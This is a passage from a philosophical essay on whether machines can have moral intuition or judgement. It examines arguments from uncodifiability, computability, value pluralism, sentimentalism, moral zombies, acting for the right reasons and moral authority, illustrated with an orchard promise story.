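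A more damaging reply, at least to the existing models, is that their designers have already done much of the moral interpretation. They gave the universalisation model the number of people interested and the conditions under which the fish would die, and they drew the trolley diagram. The formula attaches the old man's stored value of −4.88 to "breaking a promise" but does not explain how he recognises that selling an orchard would break one. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Moral dynamics* that research in this field has traditionally relied on short stories that state outright what the protagonist did and thought. Real situations come without such descriptions. Even when a story provides one, someone must still choose which principle to universalise, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle might concern everyone who fishes, everyone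 called John, or everyone on that date.

In later studies, the program does some of this work. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* puts simulated people in a queue for water and asks participants to judge those who leave it to get water sooner. The model works out what would happen if everyone did so by sending every simulated person straight for the water, instead of being given a figure. *How do People Universalize?* compares several ways a mind with limited time might imagine that outcome, since planning every person's response to every other person is extremely complex. In both studies, the researchers still chose the question "What if everyone did that?" and built a small world in which a program could answer it.

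The reply shows that the models described here leave out a large part of moral intuition, namely noticing what a situation involves. That leaves open whether a program could do this. Reinforcement learning from raw images shows that a program can sometimes learn its own features, and a language model takes a story as plain text, with no list of morally relevant facts. Even if morality can't be codified, a program might learn which features matter from case to case.

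Bodies might matter as well. In the example of the boy, the −10 stood for tears and silence, which hurt him because he needed his friends and his father. In a program, somebody types in the −10. If the body only supplies that number during learning, another source could supply it and the stored values would be the same. But people's blood vessels constrict when they fire a fake gun, which raises the possibility that a person registers the wrongness of an act partly through a bodily change at the time, as Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis would suggest. A program would then have to represent the state of a body too, which would make the model larger but not impossible. If having an intuition partly consists in being a living body in that state, however, a program could predict every verdict the old man ever gave and still have no intuitions of its own. The fake gun experiment cannot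 settle this, because it measured how the body responds to the act and not what that response contributes to the judgement.

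## Weighing reasons without rules

Someone who writes a moral formula has to decide which features of a case to include and how much each should count. Some philosophers think nobody could finish that job, because no list of rules could contain what a good person knows about how to act. Some of them have concluded that machines, which run on rules, cannot have moral judgement.

### The argument against a moral rulebook

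The best-known version is in John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which uses kindness as its example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but indulging someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance when it would deprive another person of something she has a right to. McDowell thinks that anyone who can't tell when it is wrong lacks real kindness, and that the same is true of the other virtues. He therefore treats all the virtues as parts of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

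If that ability consisted in knowing general principles, people could deduce what to do. From "Keep your promises" and "I promised to look after the orchard", they could deduce that they should look after the orchard. McDowell thinks it is implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be reduced to such principles. However subtle a person made her code of principles, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code may never have captured what she thought.

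McDowell proposes that we perceive what is salient instead of applying principles. For example, someone on her way to a pleasant party learns that a friend is in trouble and could do with comforting. She misses the party because the friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters. McDowell denies that any advance ranking of friends and parties would be right for every occasion.

Jonathan Dancy reached a similar view by thinking about reasons. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I no longer have that reason, even a weak one. This illustrates reason holism, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Dancy's particularism goes further and holds that moral thought doesn't depend on true principles.

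Together, the two philosophers' arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A good person can reliably tell what a situation calls for, and this is a kind of knowledge.
2. If a set of rules contained that knowledge, someone with no moral judgement could get the right answer in every case from the rules and the facts.
3. A feature that favours one act may count against another, so a rule that gives the feature a fixed role will fail somewhere.
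4. However many exceptions people add, new cases will turn up in which following the rules mechanically is wrong.
5. So no set of rules contains what the good person knows.

### A formula for reasons that change sides

Holism may sound like something arithmetic can't handle, but a very short formula can represent it. Compare a crowd at a concert with a crowd at a public flogging. Let $x$ be 1 if the crowd enjoys itself and 0 if it doesn't. Let $y$ be 1 if any enjoyment comes from another person's suffering, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the value of the event is

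$$V = 2x - 3y - 4xy.$$

| | Nobody enjoys it ($x = 0$) | The crowd enjoys it ($x = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Concert ($y = 0$) | 0 | 2 |
| Flogging ($y = 1$) | −3 | −5 |

The crowd's pleasure adds 2 to the concert's score but subtracts 2 from the flogging's, since a crowd that enjoys a flogging makes it worse. The last term produces this reversal. Without it, the flogging would score −3 with a silent crowd and −1 with a delighted one, as if the crowd's delight partly made up for the flogging.

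The toy model of the orchard story has no term of this kind, so a kept promise always adds 2 to its sum. Dancy would object to that, and a programmer could meet the objection by adding products of features. Another of McDowell's claims is that a virtuous person doesn't always weigh reasons against each other, because some reasons *silence* others. To a courageous person, in a situation that calls for courage, the danger is no reason at all to run away. A product can represent this too, by multiplying the weight of the danger by zero.

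So a learned function can represent a reason that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. The formula doesn't show that a program could learn the right function, since I made up the −4 for the example. Two features have only one product, but twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 possible combinations in all. If the effect of each feature could depend on every other in an arbitrary way, a program would need evidence about each of the million combinations. Learning is feasible only if most combinations make no difference, or if similar cases usually deserve similar verdicts.

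As with the models of trolleys and fishing hooks, somebody has to supply the formula's features, for instance by deciding whether $y$ is 1 when a crowd laughs at a clown who falls off a ladder.

### Replies in defence of principles

The formula also creates a difficulty for particularists, because it is itself a rule. Under this rule, pleasure improves an event unless it comes from another's suffering, in which case it makes the event worse. Holism about reasons is therefore compatible with codifying them in rules, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued. To get from holism to particularism, one must add that the exceptions never end. For example, perhaps it isn't bad for a crowd to enjoy the humiliation of a cruel official, unless he is already broken, and so on. McDowell relies on this claim but does not prove it. He says it should seem plausible "to an unprejudiced eye", which a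 defender of principles can deny.

Roger Crisp suggests that the reversals disappear when people state their reasons more fully. Perhaps my reason to return a book I borrowed from you is that it belongs to you, rather than simply that I borrowed it. If you stole the book, I never had that reason. Particularists answer that the fuller reason will have exceptions too. If the owner wants his matches back to burn down a barn, ownership may count for very little.

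Other defenders of principles make weaker claims for them. Ross's principle about promises gives only a reason to keep them, so when a promise conflicts with another duty, a person has to study the situation and form an opinion about which matters more. Such principles avoid most counterexamples, but they still don't give a machine a verdict. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" or "mechanical" rules as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy, one that treats anyone who relies on moral rules as a sort of primitive. Few serious defenders of rules fit that description. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill, for example, said that rules of conduct need exceptions.

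The reply most relevant to machines is about learning. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, learning the word this way would be a miracle. If they do have something in common, there is a pattern, and somebody might in principle state it. A particularist can answer that only people who already share certain concerns can see the pattern, and that no description in neutral terms would reveal it. This position is coherent, but a particularist who takes it accepts that there is something to learn from examples.

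### From "no rulebook" to "no program"

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the uncodifiability argument to autonomous weapons in 2015. Their first argument has a simple form:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They mean this to hold for every future machine. They also don't need particularism to be true, since Mill, Ross and many other friends of principles agree that applying a principle takes judgement. They leave open what else judgement requires, which might be consciousness or practical wisdom, but they think no computer could have it. They accept that a weapon might still make fewer mistakes of fact than a soldier, and fewer mistakes in carrying out a decision. (Their second argument is about acting for the right reasons.)

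"Codifiable" can have a narrow or a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, morality is codifiable if people can state it as rules that someone without moral judgement could apply. McDowell's argument gives some support to the claim that morality isn't codifiable in this sense. But a machine need not depend on anyone's ability to state the rules. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) contrasts early AI, which relied on people to express their knowledge in explicit if-then rules, with machine learning, in which many rules for action remain implicit. A language model's developers could not find a rule about when a promise lapses even by reading all the model's parameters.

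In the wide sense, morality is codifiable if any finite procedure gives the right answers. A machine does need morality to be codifiable in this sense, because a trained network is an algorithm. A clerk with no moral sense could do its arithmetic by hand, given enough time. But the failure of the codes that people write is poor evidence about procedures that nobody could write. The argument looks sound only if "codifiable" changes meaning between the first premise and the second.

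McDowell says that no universal formula could capture a person's moral outlook, meaning a formula that states what she knows and could serve as a premise in her reasoning. He allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for expecting a person to go on behaving in a certain way. So his argument leaves room for a mechanism that produces the right behaviour without containing a statement of what goodness requires.

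Moral verdicts on short stories are computable in the strict mathematical sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,000, or about $10^{4699}$, possible texts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A finite table could list each text beside the verdict that one particular wise reader would give it on one particular day, and a program could look up the answer even if the verdicts followed no pattern. Nobody could build the table, since the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But because the table is mathematically possible, a sceptic has to argue that no program small enough to run, trained on as many examples as people could supply, would come close to the wise reader, and reason holism alone doesn't establish that.

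### Practical wisdom as a power

Some Aristotelians think that training on examples is the wrong approach altogether. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons begin with Aristotle's distinction between natural and full virtue. A person with natural virtue has good habits and wants to do right. Full virtue also requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do when habits and general principles are not enough. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire something like good habits, which would put it at what they call "nice teenager level", but they deny that it could become wise.

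In one of Groff and Symons's examples, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is at a conference. Then you get the chance to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life, but you would have to spend a night away from home. Some people would forgive you for going. A nice teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a trained machine to be just as rigid. They also discuss the painter Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Even people who excuse him because of the paintings would probably blame him if he had painted badly.

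Groff and Symons mainly argue that a machine has no good way to rank conflicting values. Developers might train it on examples of respect for persons and examples of fairness. In a hospital with too few beds, it would have to decide which principle to follow. Developers could add a third set of examples to govern that decision, but Groff and Symons ask whether what the machine learned from that set would also need ranking.

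This regress threatens a system that applies each principle separately and then consults a ranking. A network trained on whole cases, including cases of conflict, doesn't have to work that way. The formula for the flogging contains no general ranking of pleasure and suffering, yet it produces a verdict on each combination. Groff and Symons would reply that a machine's actions derive only from its training examples or its rules. That is probably true in some sense, but a wise person's judgement also derives from her upbringing and experience. They need to show that wisdom can't arise from the way a machine learns, not just that this is hard to imagine.

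Groff and Symons also say that *phronesis* is "by definition" a power that nobody can turn into a program. If so, no program has it, but it becomes an open question whether any human being does. Angus had a similar complaint about Weizenbaum's idea of judgment. Groff and Symons hold that anyone who believes in *phronesis* must reject the view that causation is fundamentally a matter of regular sequences, whether certain or probable. Readers who think that wise people's brains follow such regularities therefore have reason to doubt Groff and Symons's account of wisdom. The two also admit that their argument should not persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian, who does not need their distinction between the teenager and the sage.

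The prediction of teenage rigidity is easier to check. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a much more favourable view of current systems, holding that frontier language models can reason coherently about how general moral commitments apply to particular situations. If so, some machines can already do more than rigidly apply the rule that a promise must be kept. Coherent reasoning falls well short of wisdom, since a person can reason coherently about the geraniums and still make the wrong choice. Tests of how models weigh conflicting values would be better evidence.

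### Going on in the same way

McDowell thinks people resist his conclusion because of a prejudice about reason. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025) describes this prejudice as the idea that rational action has to be consistent, and that consistency seems to require following something like a rule. McDowell argues against this idea with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

A teacher tells a pupil to add 2 each time, and he writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. After 1000 he writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". Saying "add 2" to himself wouldn't have settled which rule he was following, since he might have understood those words in his own way too. McDowell wants to change our picture of why this doesn't happen, not to make us worry that it will. He quotes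 the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that what keeps people together is their shared sense of what is similar to what, what is outrageous, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Cavell calls this "the whirl of organism".

Applied to machines, the argument would be that neither rules nor examples determine how to go on in a new case, that only shared human reactions make one continuation correct, and that machines don't share them. It is stronger than the complaint about rulebooks because it applies even where a rule exists. But this breadth is also a weakness, since McDowell says that mathematics depends on shared reactions just as ethics does, though less obviously. If this dependence kept machines from making moral judgements, it would also keep them from doing addition.

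One could accept that a calculator doesn't really add, and that we merely treat the marks on its screen as sums. In the same way, a program's "admirable" might be a judgement only because people read it as one. This is a serious view about what it takes to follow a rule or mean something by a word, but it gives no reason to expect the program to get the next case wrong, just as it gives no reason to expect a calculator to get sums above 1000 wrong.

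The example still describes a practical problem. Many functions fit any finite set of training cases but disagree about new ones, so how a network handles a new case depends partly on which kinds of function its design and training favour. Human beings favour some continuations because of their common nature, which a network lacks, so it may generalise from a similarity that no person would notice. However, a language model learns from an enormous record of what people have called outrageous, forgiving or cruel, and that record contains many traces of the reactions Cavell lists.

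McDowell's account of moral teaching resembles machine learning in one respect. A pupil learns what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and can then handle new ones. McDowell finds it mysterious how anyone could guess a universal formula from so little. He thinks it more sensible to say that teaching alters the pupil's sensitivity to similarities between situations. Training a network also adjusts its responses to similarities, without requiring it to formulate a principle. McDowell would add that the pupil starts with a human nature and a shared form of life. It is an open question how far text can substitute for that background.

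### What computers cannot decide

A different argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that some well-defined problems have no algorithmic solution. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose somebody had such a program, $H$. She could use it to write another program, $D$, which takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ runs forever. If $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. Now she gives $D$ its own text. If $H$ predicts that $D$ will stop, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ predicts that $D$ will run forever, $D$ stops. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

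Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this to a military drone that has learned its moral commitments from data. It must destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has already locked on to an airbase when civilians gather beside it, apparently as human shields. It must now work out whether a strike is still consistent with its commitments. If the calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the strike without having decided to. No "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will always reach a decision. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that machines of this type cannot be moral agents.

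The halting problem does not support that conclusion. Turing's proof rules out a single procedure that can tell whether any given program will stop, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs stop. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its developers can limit the number of tokens, so it always stops. An engineer could also give the drone two seconds to decide and make it abort the mission if it takes longer. Even where nobody can prove that a program will always reach a decision, it may in fact always do so, so Passamonti cannot infer from the lack of a guarantee that the program is unable to decide.

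He also assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on. People sometimes freeze, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a given officer won't. If the brain's processes are computations, Turing's result applies to them too. The halting problem provides no evidence that they aren't computations.

Some problems are computable in principle but would take far too long to solve. Passamonti cites Stenseke (2023), who argues that moral problems are intractable because moral choices can be combined in so many ways. Someone who faces 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion possible plans, and someone who faces 60 has about a billion billion. Any machine or person that had to examine every plan before acting would never act. People get by with habits, rough comparisons and the kind of shortened search that Crockett describes, and a program could use shortcuts too. Intractability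 is therefore a good objection to a perfect moral calculator but a weak one to a program that copies human intuition, which is itself imperfect.

### When truths about value don't fit together

Matthieu Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) starts from a hopeful remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things form a connected web while lies don't fit in. If he is right, a language model could use the truths it has learned to fill in missing ones and correct errors in its training data.

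Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. There is one X on a three-by-three board. You know that it isn't in the first row or the third, so it must be in the second. You also know that it isn't in the square where the second row meets the third column. You can then work out that the X isn't in the third column. Geography is similar, because if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague must be east of Paris.

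Queloz argues that truths about value are probably less cooperative. He draws on value pluralism, which he breaks down into four claims:

- There are many distinct values, which don't all reduce to one, such as happiness.
- Some of them conflict by their nature, as truthfulness may conflict with kindness.
- Often no common currency or fixed order of priority settles the conflict.
- So we shouldn't expect truths about value to form a consistent and coherent system.

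The old man in the orchard story ought to keep his promise, and he ought to be with his grandchildren while they are small. On Queloz's view, both may be true, and discovering the conflict doesn't show that he has made a mistake, as it would if two of his beliefs about geography contradicted each other. Whichever he chooses, the other remains as regret, or as a sense that he owes somebody an apology. A model that treated the conflict as an error and removed it would represent his situation less accurately. Since neither obligation follows from the other, a model that had learned only about promises couldn't infer what he owes to his grandchildren.

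Defenders of systematic moral theories can challenge each of these claims. A utilitarian denies that there are many basic values, and a Kantian denies that real duties ever conflict. A pluralist can also avoid the contradiction by stating the truths more carefully. "His promise gives him a reason to stay" is consistent with "his grandchildren give him a reason to go". But these reasons have no common measure, so the model still has no general way to infer which one should take priority.

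The lack of a common currency does rule out some models. Suppose staying and leaving are *on a par*, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are comparable although neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If a program gives each a score of 10, a slightly sunnier room in the son's house might raise leaving to 10.1 and make it the better choice. But when options are on a par, such a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. A single score can't represent this, but a program could keep separate scores for fidelity and family, and call one option better only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. Kaleido, a model that Queloz discusses, already lists conflicting values separately and scores how relevant each is to the situation. He thinks it can usefully remind people of considerations they have missed but is no better able to go beyond its training data.

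People also have gaps in their moral experience, yet they manage to judge new cases, which they couldn't do if earlier cases were no guide to later ones. So values must have some regularity even if they don't form a deductive system, and a network that generalises by resemblance might pick it up. Queloz's argument gives a reason to expect this to be harder than learning geography, but not to think it impossible, and he presents the difficulty as a hurdle.

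It also matters whether the model is supposed to learn what is right or what people find right. Truths about value may conflict, but it is an ordinary fact that a certain reader admires the old man and would admire him less if he had stayed for the inheritance. Queloz quotes a joint essay in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams deny that morality has a hidden order for theorists to discover. They say the only thing a moral theory could be homing in on is people's own moral consciousness, which anyone can consult at any time. That consciousness is the right target for a model of moral intuition. Queloz allows that a better model might in principle reliably predict what people consider morally relevant.

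*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that current AI architectures have trouble with values because they are indifferent to systematic structure in every domain. If so, a different kind of program might solve the problem, and we could infer little about algorithms in general from the current difficulty.

Queloz's last argument would hold even if a model predicted people perfectly. A program might correctly predict that the old man will stay with the pear trees, but he would still have to make up his mind. Similarly, someone torn between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can ask an adviser which career the relevant considerations favour, but she still has to decide whether to take it, and Queloz thinks nobody else can do that for her. The more her values conflict, the more depends on her own judgement of what is important.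 Muriel Leuenberger has argued that this personal side of deliberation counts against building AI advisers fitted to individual users, and Queloz responds in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. Their exchange, like Weizenbaum's main conclusion, concerns what people should hand over to machines.

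## Feeling, attitude and having something at stake

A program could predict what the old man will decide, and what every neighbour will think of him, without making any moral judgement of its own. Whether it could make one depends on what a moral judgement is. Philosophers disagree about this in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Some hold that making a moral judgement requires feeling something, while others hold that feeling at most helps.

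### What a machine would need under each theory

A program might read the orchard story and print "It would be wrong of him to sell", but that may not be enough for it to count as having judged that selling is wrong.

Sentimentalists tie morality to emotional response, but they disagree about how. For Jesse Prinz, to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, which he understands as a standing disposition to feel emotions such as anger and guilt. If he is right, a program with no emotions cannot judge an act wrong, even if it prints a sentence saying so. Other sentimentalists tie emotion to the moral facts, holding roughly that an act is wrong if it would arouse disapproval in an impartial and well-informed observer. A program might discover that an act would arouse this response without disapproving of anything itself, much as a colour-blind chemist can use an instrument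 to establish that a dye is red.

Neo-sentimentalists hold that to judge an act wrong is to judge that certain emotions, such as guilt, would be a fitting response to it. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues from this that someone without moral emotions cannot fully grasp "morally wrong". He compares such a person to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours make people calm or tired, because that depends on how the colours look.

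*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) replies that it would be odd to say this woman has no concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. This seems right about the concept. But if a new shade had an effect that nobody had recorded and that she couldn't predict by such reasoning, she would have to wait for sighted people to tell her. A machine that knew guilt only from what people had written might likewise have to wait for people to tell it about a wrong that nobody had yet felt guilty about.

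Expressivists hold that a moral judgement is an attitude, not a belief. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact and might as well have written "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks that show disapproval. Later expressivists replaced the exclamation with calmer states. Allan Gibbard, for example, treats a moral judgement as something like a plan, which may cover situations the planner will never face. To judge that the old man would be wrong to sell is, very roughly, to plan not to sell if one were in his position. A plan need not involve any feeling, but it must guide conduct. If the program had agreed to look after someone's orchard, the state behind its printed sentence would have to dispose it to keep watering the trees.

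For rational intuitionists such as Ross, who take some moral truths to be self-evident, a machine would need understanding. Semler borrows a test for this from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. An intuitionist might object that seeing a truth to be self-evident is a conscious experience as well as a set of abilities. Understanding would then require consciousness, but still not emotion.

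On realist tracking views, there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a good judge's verdicts track them. If the facts of the case had been different in a way that mattered, she would have judged differently. A machine wouldn't need feelings to do this, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature without feeling warm. But nobody has an independent way to check whether the machine's verdicts are right. In a society that approved of slavery, a program trained to agree with people would have classified slavery as acceptable, and its builders would have thought it accurate.

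| Account | What the machine would need | Does a lack of feeling rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimentalism about judgements | Emotions of its own | Yes, if emotions must be felt |
| Sentimentalism about moral facts | A good model of a suitable observer's emotions | No |
| Neo-sentimentalism | A grasp of when guilt or anger is fitting | Disputed |
| Expressivism | An attitude or plan that guides what it does | Only if the attitude must be felt |
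| Rational intuitionism | Understanding of moral concepts | Only if understanding must be conscious |
| Realist tracking | Verdicts that vary with the moral facts | No |

So anyone who says machines can't make moral judgements because they have no feelings is relying on a controversial theory and needs an argument for it.

### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers one. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experience. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films, and there is nothing it is like to be it. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without compassion or remorse. Véliz asks whether such a creature makes sense as a moral agent, and concludes that it doesn't. She thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies already. Her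 reasoning is roughly this:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms cannot feel either.
5. So they are not moral agents.

In Véliz's example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it does so for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain. People who think about harming someone may flinch as they remember being hurt, and Véliz calls this capacity an "internal moral lab". She doesn't think they need to have felt every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a being that had felt nothing would have values only as "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each one.

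Véliz describes her view as Humean, after David Hume's claim that belief never moves anyone to act without some passion. Semler can accept much of this and still reject step 3. On a popular modern version of Hume's theory, a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, and it need not come with any feeling. In one of Semler's examples, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her desire explains why she goes to the cupboard, but it doesn't feel like anything to have it. The same may be true of her further desire to share what she knows. If a machine could want a stranger to be well in this sense, the stranger's pain could be its reason for acting.

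Véliz's reader will probably feel that such a machine still wouldn't care. Semler tries to weaken this intuition with cases in which people understand a harm without having felt it. Mel, who has been sad, can't claim on that basis to understand what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent it if she did. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. They can also apply the concept of pain to others without feeling anything at the time. But Mel has felt sad, and the people who judge it wrong to hurt an octopus have felt pain, so the cases don't show that a being with no experience could come to understand harm. Semler concedes this and calls her claim speculative to that extent.

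People born unable to feel pain come closer to the case in one respect. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve such patients. They estimated the pain in written descriptions of painful events about as highly as other people did, but gave lower estimates for videos of injuries without facial expressions or cries. Véliz says that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experience of pain. The patients' responses to the written descriptions count against this, at least if rating someone's pain correctly is a sign of understanding it. She could reply that the patients had enough feeling to build on, since they had known fear and grief. The video results suggest that a lack of feeling matters most when nobody has described or expressed the pain.

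Some of Véliz's other evidence is now dated. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay, Seth Lazar recalls asking Anthropic's language model Claude to help him find people who had asked online how to get around unjust or absurd rules. He says the model was reluctant and explained why, and was reassured after he answered its concerns. Véliz could reply that his answers were just further input. That may be so, but she would have to show that the model only appeared to be persuaded before she could use the impossibility of persuasion as evidence that algorithms lack reasons.

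Véliz's argument also doesn't show that a program's verdicts would be wrong. A moral zombie, by definition, says exactly what a person would say about the old man. She argues separately that real machines will go wrong because programmers can only give them proxies for moral reasons. For example, a machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This is the argument from codifiability again, and it has the same weakness when applied to networks that learn from examples.

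Her main worry is that if people start to blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame. This practical risk is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it does not show that the machine isn't one.

### Acting for the right reasons

Véliz's conclusion rests on a claim about reasons, and other philosophers reach that claim without starting from pain. In their second argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) think it would be morally objectionable to send a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if it chose them as well as any soldier.

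Purves and his colleagues compare it with two imaginary soldiers in a just war. The racist soldier has always longed to kill members of a certain ethnic group, and most of the invading army happens to belong to it. He enlists, kills only enemy combatants and obeys all the rules, but he kills each of them out of hatred. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason against an act, and he fights well because he likes following orders. Most people would be uneasy about deploying either man, even if he never killed anyone he shouldn't have. Purves and his colleagues say this is because neither man acts for the right reasons.

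They argue that a machine is in the same position as a sociopath, or a worse one. On one leading theory, acting for a reason means acting because of a belief and a desire. On another, it means treating some consideration as counting in favour of what one does. They think a machine has no beliefs or desires and can't treat anything as a reason, so it can't act for any reasons, including the right ones.

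Purves and colleagues conclude that the absence of right reasons counts against using such a weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapon would make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the awkward consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children, because it would choose its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. They reply that the discriminating mine might still be better overall because it spares the children.

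Part of the unease about the two soldiers may come from what they would do in other circumstances. The racist might kill a prisoner if nobody were watching, and the sociopath might shoot a child if ordered to. A person who acts for the right reasons would do neither. To that extent, acting for the right reasons makes a difference to behaviour that can be detected by changing the details of a case, just as changing the orchard story can show what a program's label depends on. If a machine passed every such test, the remaining objection would be that it lacks beliefs and desires.

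Semler surveys the leading theories of belief in the philosophy of mind and finds none on which belief requires feeling. On representational theories, to believe something is to have an internal representation that plays a certain role. On functionalist theories, a belief is any state with the right causal connections to perception, other states and behaviour. A machine could have beliefs on either kind of theory, though it would take research on its internal states to show that a particular machine does.

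### A life behind the words

Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks this focus on mechanisms misses what is distinctive about ethics. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

Sparrow imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught that people should always do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. A friend tells Adam about an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. Adam consults it, follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

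Sparrow expects most readers to find this a caricature of moral thinking. Yet nobody thinks worse of Brian for using an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, or of Charles for letting a good mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. Adam can't hand over his decision the way Brian could hand over his sum to anyone competent, because any remorse Adam felt would be for what *he* had decided, whoever had advised him.

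This contrast shows that Adam shouldn't hand over the decision, but not that anything is wrong with the app. It would have been just as shallow of him to phone the human experts and obey them without thinking. Sparrow therefore draws a further point about machines from Gaita's account of moral authority. He remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. Suppose the old man's grandson wants to get out of an inconvenient promise, and the old man tells him that a promise still binds when it becomes hard to keep. A stranger who has never kept a promise could say the same thing, but the grandson has reason to listen to his grandfather because his grandfather can, in Gaita's phrase, "stand behind" the words.

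Sparrow denies that a machine could have such authority. He argues that it has no life that could show whether it understands what is at stake, and no face or body in which others could see that it is serious. Guilt could not blight its life, forgiveness could not transform it, and nobody could pity it for having become a wrongdoer. A moral decision would therefore never be a decision *for the machine*, and it could offer advice only as a book does. He says this holds "for the foreseeable future" but admits that he struggles to imagine this ever changing.

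Sparrow is persuasive about why people listen to one another, but it is much less clear that judgement requires authority. The stranger who tells the grandson to keep his promise may be a hypocrite, and the boy may be right to ignore him, but the stranger has still made a correct moral judgement. Sparrow also claims that neither "wise" nor "foolish" applies to machines, because wise machines could not distinguish themselves from foolish ones. Yet people do compare written advice by asking whether the reasons are sound and what happened to those who followed it. Sparrow regards this as a measure of reliability, which he thinks has no place in ethics. His view is hard to accept in full, since most people would stop listening to a friend whose advice had led three others into cruelty.

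The idea of having something at stake remains. The old man's judgement lost him his field and years that he could have spent near his grandchildren. A reader of the story has no stake in the orchard, but she can lose something through promises in her own life, and this may be part of her response to the line about the gate. If moral intuition includes that, an algorithm won't gain it just by reaching accurate verdicts. A sceptic about Sparrow's view can reply that it explains why an intuition is important in a human life, and that the intuition itself might exist without anything at stake.

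### Whether people need emotion in order to judge

Sentimentalism about judgements holds that judging consists in a disposition to feel. If so, people who lose the feeling should lose the judgement too, and doctors can partly check whether they do.

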